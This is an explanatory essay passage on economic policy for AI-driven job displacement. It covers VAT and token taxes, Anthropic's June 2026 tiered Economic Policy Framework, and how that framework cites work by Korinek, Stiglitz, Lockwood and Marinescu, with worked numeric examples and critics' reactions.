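| Furniture maker sells a table to a household | $300 | $30 | $10 | $20 |

The government receives $30, or 10% of the final price. Suppose the sawmill offers to sell the wood for $100 in cash, with no tax and no invoice. The furniture maker saves $10 on the wood, but without an invoice it can't claim the $10 credit and owes the government the full $30. Together, the two businesses gain nothing from cheating. The furniture maker will normally want an invoice, which also gives the tax office a record of the sawmill's sale.

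The household that makes the final purchase gets no credit, so it has no reason to refuse a discount for cash. This explains Horton's qualifier, "to an extent". But even if the furniture maker disappeared without filing a tax return, the government would already have $10 from the sawmill, whereas it would have nothing under an ordinary sales tax.

The credits also solve the problem of a token tax falling on businesses, since companies, unlike households, would reclaim the tax on AI services they bought. A token tax designed as Korinek and Lockwood recommend is close to a VAT on a single product.

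Horton's other claim, that a VAT is non-distortionary, is too strong for today's economy. It holds for investment, because businesses get back the tax on their inputs, and a VAT at a constant rate doesn't favor spending now over saving for later. But as Korinek and Lockwood showed, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on labor income plus a tax on the wealth people already have. With a 25% VAT, $100 of wages buys goods worth $80 before tax, the same as with a 20% income tax and no VAT, so the two taxes discourage working an extra shift equally. People can also avoid a VAT by doing more for themselves, such as cooking instead of eating out.

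The claim would become more accurate as AI took over more work, because a tax can't discourage much labor if people do little of it. So Horton's argument is strongest in the fast-moving scenarios for which Anthropic listed the VAT. Even then, people could still evade the tax or do untaxed work at home, and Korinek and Lockwood expect both to matter more.

Critics of a VAT usually object that it weighs most heavily on the poor, who spend a larger part of their income. If one household earns $33,000 and spends all of it, and another earns $330,000 and spends half, a 10% VAT takes $3,000 from the first, about 9% of its income, and $15,000 from the second, less than 5%. Korinek and Lockwood replied that a VAT should be judged as part of the whole system of taxes and benefits. If the government divided the $18,000 equally between the two households, each would get $9,000, and the poorer one would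 come out $6,000 ahead.

That reply depends on the government paying the money out, which a VAT does not guarantee, and on the tax being in place when it is needed. Korinek and Lockwood wanted governments to strengthen their consumption taxes now, whereas Anthropic grouped the VAT with responses to rapid change. A country without a VAT would have to register businesses, set up tax credits and train officials while its revenue from taxes on wages was already falling.

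## Members' work in Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework

On 10 June 2026, eight months after listing other people's ideas, Anthropic published its own proposals for what the US government should do if AI displaces workers, in the Economic Policy Framework. The framework does not mention the council, but four of its 30 footnotes cite work by two founding members, Anton Korinek and Ioana Marinescu.

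### The three tiers

Anthropic (2026) arranged its proposals by the unemployment rate, which the government measures regularly and most people understand. It also wanted officials to watch wages, underemployment and the labor share, because people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. Its stated aim was to "buy time" for workers, firms and governments to adapt.

The lowest tier is for unemployment of about 5%, a rate that looks normal even though workers have to change jobs faster than they can adapt. Anthropic's main proposal for this tier is an investment account for every American, built on the accounts that the federal government has begun to open for children at birth. Young adults and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI would get accounts next, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move. The existing accounts can hold only index funds, according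 to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company wants them to hold stakes in AI companies too. The accounts would need to start early, since $5,000 earning 5% a year grows to about $6,400 in five years and $13,300 in 20. Anthropic therefore conceded that they would not help someone who loses a job soon.

At about 10% unemployment, the priority becomes extending unemployment insurance. A program from 1970 already extends benefits in states with high unemployment, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggested making the extension automatic and the same in every state. People who had used up their benefits, or who couldn't find a first job, could get monthly payments for basic needs.

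The highest tier begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. The government would then replace income for a large part of the workforce, and benefits would gradually move toward a common floor instead of depending on each person's previous wage. This would require new taxes, and Anthropic named several possible ones but was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

Unemployment is a doubtful trigger for those taxes. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and his colleagues published three months later, unemployment reaches nearly 12% in 2030. That is below the 14.8% of April 2020, so the economy would still be in the 10% tier. Yet the labor share would already have dropped by a quarter, which is the reason for the new taxes. Anthropic's wider list of signals might reveal the problem, but the company didn't specify how far the labor share would have to fall before the government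 acted.

Along with the framework, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on policies like these and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that few details of the research fund were available that day and that US unemployment was only 4.3%. In July, Anthropic said most grants would be between $5 million and $30 million, enough for roughly seven to 40 projects. It was interested in trials of unconditional income, guaranteed jobs and capital accounts. It also suggested a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected programs for job seekers to test how well the programs would handle a major disruption.

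### Korinek and Stiglitz on steering technology

Anthropic committed to supporting rules and incentives to slow the pace at which firms displace workers through automation if job losses reached the level of the 10% tier and exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It based this commitment on *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), a theoretical paper by Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz.

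Many economists would let firms adopt whichever technology produces the most, then tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz asked what happens when compensation is expensive. Suppose one technology gives owners of capital $100 and costs workers $20, while another gives each group $30. The first produces more in total. If the government can move money without waste, it can take $50 from owners and give it to workers, leaving owners with a gain of $50 and workers with a gain of $30. Nobody would then prefer the second technology. But if every dollar that reaches workers costs owners $2, the same transfer uses up the owners' entire gain. The second technology is then better for owners and no worse for workers.

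A tax on robots is one way to steer. In the model in Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), an earlier version of the paper, robots can do the same work as people, so wages can't rise above the cost of a robot. If a robot costs $40,000 a year, a $2,000 tax raises that ceiling to $42,000 for every worker who competes with it. Owners of capital lose, and the economy produces somewhat less. Whether the tax is worthwhile depends on how much weight society gives to workers' incomes and how well it could help workers in other ways.

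As technology lowers the value of labor, the case for steering gets stronger at first. Past a certain point, wages contribute so little to living standards that protecting them achieves less, and the government should redistribute more instead. Anthropic's tiers follow a similar order, with measures to slow displacement at 10% unemployment and large-scale redistribution if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks.

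The paper supports Anthropic's proposal less directly than that similarity suggests, because Korinek and Stiglitz were mainly concerned with which technologies to develop, while Anthropic wanted to manage how quickly firms adopted them. On tax credits for companies that retain workers, Anthropic cited other economists, including Pascual Restrepo, whose work on gradual automation is more relevant to the speed of adoption.

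The idea also predates the council. Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) had written a version of the paper by August 2020, before Anthropic existed. One of their examples of technology that helps workers was an intelligent assistant that makes people more productive, which is how Anthropic often describes Claude.

It can be hard to tell which uses of AI help workers. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, discussed the problem at Harvard in September 2026 with Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that McCrory's team wants to test whether Anthropic can steer its technology toward assisting workers, though he didn't know if that was possible. Furman asked how McCrory would classify a model that replaced Furman's research assistant. McCrory answered that it would augment Furman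 and displace the assistant.

Anthropic insisted that any rules on pace apply to every firm, because a company that slows down alone loses its market to the others. This is a sound argument for regulation, but it also means that Anthropic has promised to support a law without promising to slow its own sales.

### Korinek and Lockwood on the tax base

For the highest tier, Anthropic cited an essay by Korinek and Lockwood for the point that tax revenue shrinks relative to the economy when labor's share of income falls. This happens because governments tax capital more lightly than wages.

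Suppose workers earn $60 and owners earn $40, and the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. It collects $18 from workers and $6 from owners, or 24% of all income. AI then raises capital income to $72 while wages stay at $60. Revenue grows to $28.80, but total income grows to $132, so the government now collects 21.8% of it. The proportions are close to those in Korinek's extreme scenario, in which capital income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, according to The State of AI.

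The government has $4.80 more than before, but if supporting people without work costs an extra $6, it still runs short even though the country is much richer.

Anthropic accepted this analysis but did not adopt all of Korinek and Lockwood's recommendations. It listed the consumption taxes they favored as only one option, and grouped taxes on tokens, computing power and revenue together without ranking them. It did not mention their proposal to tax economic rents, which are returns beyond what is needed to justify an investment, such as monopoly profits in AI. The first option on its list was a higher capital gains tax, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggested that day as a way to fund a basic income.

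The two sets of proposals are closer on ownership. Korinek and Lockwood were interested in public funds that invest in AI companies, because the returns would be large only if AI was very profitable. Anthropic listed such funds as a possibility for the highest tier. Its proposal to put AI shares in personal accounts applies the same idea much earlier.

### Marinescu's digital dividend

In the same list, Anthropic cited Marinescu for "digital dividends", the universal cash benefit from her essay. Unlike much of the US safety net, the benefit would not require recipients to work or look for work. Because it would already exist, the government could raise it in a crisis without designing a new program.

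She has since suggested a sales tax on digital companies generally, because a broad tax is harder to avoid than one on AI alone. The government would invest the revenue and pay people from the returns. If the tax raised $50 billion a year and the fund earned 5%, the first year's revenue would yield $2.5 billion a year, less than $10 for each American adult. After ten years of contributions, the annual payment would be around $100.

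These sums are one reason Marinescu wants to begin early. She also expects people to agree more easily on sharing the gains before they know who will win and lose. A small tax would slow the spread of AI slightly, which could help if workers need time to find new jobs. The main objections are that digital companies can move their sales across borders to avoid the tax, and that job losses might come long before the fund was large enough to replace anyone's wages.

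Anthropic used the same reasoning about compound growth to put its capital accounts in the lowest tier. But it left the digital dividend in the highest tier, where a new fund would have little time to grow. A footnote credits Marinescu with the idea, though the framework omits the early start that the idea depends on.

### What became of the October ideas

The framework also changed the place of the four ideas that Anthropic had linked to council members in October 2025.

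| Idea and member | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits (Tyler Cowen) | Nearly all scenarios | Absent |
| Insurance for workers displaced by AI (Marinescu) | Moderate disruption | Split between the 5% and 10% tiers |
| Token and compute taxes (Korinek) | Moderate disruption | Possible taxes in the highest tier |
| Value-added tax (John Horton) | Fast change | "Broad-based consumption taxes", also only possible, in the highest tier |

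Marinescu's insurance proposal is the member proposal most fully reflected in the framework, though Anthropic split its parts between two tiers and didn't credit her. Anthropic put wage insurance in the 5% tier, citing encouraging American evidence and less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany. Longer unemployment benefits are in the 10% tier, along with help for workers in hard-hit industries, such as retraining and relocation money. Anthropic supported the longer benefits with other economists' research, although Marinescu has studied the same question.

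Anthropic's position changed most on taxes on AI use. It may have become more cautious about taxing its own product, or it may have wanted better evidence first. In its July research agenda, Anthropic noted a lack of evidence on who would bear the cost of a token tax. The framework omits permitting reform, but this doesn't show that Anthropic abandoned the idea, since permitting had less to do with the framework's subject.

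These citations don't show that the council advised Anthropic, because staff could have found every cited paper without speaking to its author. Korinek's case is especially unclear because he had joined the staff three months earlier and could have suggested his own work as a colleague. Marinescu was not on staff, so her footnote is better evidence that an outside member's thinking reached the company, but it cites a published essay rather than a conversation.

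### Reactions and McCrory's token tax

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) gave Anthropic some credit for being specific and called it the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. But the paper described the wider debate as "a soup, not a plan", influenced partly by the business interests of large technology companies. It also pointed out that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to a union. Anthropic promised to consult unions, but its framework contains no proposal to give workers more say in how employers use AI.

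Fortune (2026) quoted a sharper critic, DeVaan, who has studied donations by the very rich: "The fox can't guard the henhouse." She was criticizing Anthropic's philanthropy and corporate self-regulation more than the three tiers. She wanted governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Anthropic had made a similar request, for a government unit to track AI's effects on the economy, but it still chooses which outside studies its own $200 million fund pays for.

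In July, McCrory wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which gave skeptics a reason to doubt the urgency. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, contrasted this finding with Amodei's repeated warnings. The two positions are compatible if the losses are still to come, and McCrory said at Harvard that companies need time and costly reorganization before AI changes much.

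At the same event he defended a token tax for different reasons than Korinek and Lockwood. According to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, a Chinese-language account by 赵 (2026), he described the tax as a way to discourage excessive adoption and compared it to taxes on carbon or tobacco. He also said governments should consider consumption taxes if the labor share falls. The Crimson's report of the evening doesn't include the token tax remark.

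Suppose a firm saves $2,000 a year by replacing a worker with AI, and the job loss costs the worker and the public $10,000. The firm ignores that cost, so it automates even though society loses $8,000. A $3,000 tax on the tokens would stop the firm from automating. A firm that stood to save $30,000 would pay the tax and still automate.

That tax would have to fall on businesses, because they decide whether to replace workers. Korinek and Lockwood's token tax would exempt businesses, since it is meant to raise money without discouraging useful investment. Korinek has listed both raising revenue and discouraging harm as reasons to tax AI, but a single token tax can't do both well. Tokens are also harder to tax than carbon, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the effect of a thousand tokens depends on whether they replace a clerk or help a nurse.

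McCrory's argument also fits badly with the framework's timing. A tax meant to slow displacement has to take effect before most of the displacement happens, so it belongs in the 10% tier with the other measures that address its pace. In October, Anthropic had placed token taxes at about that tier.
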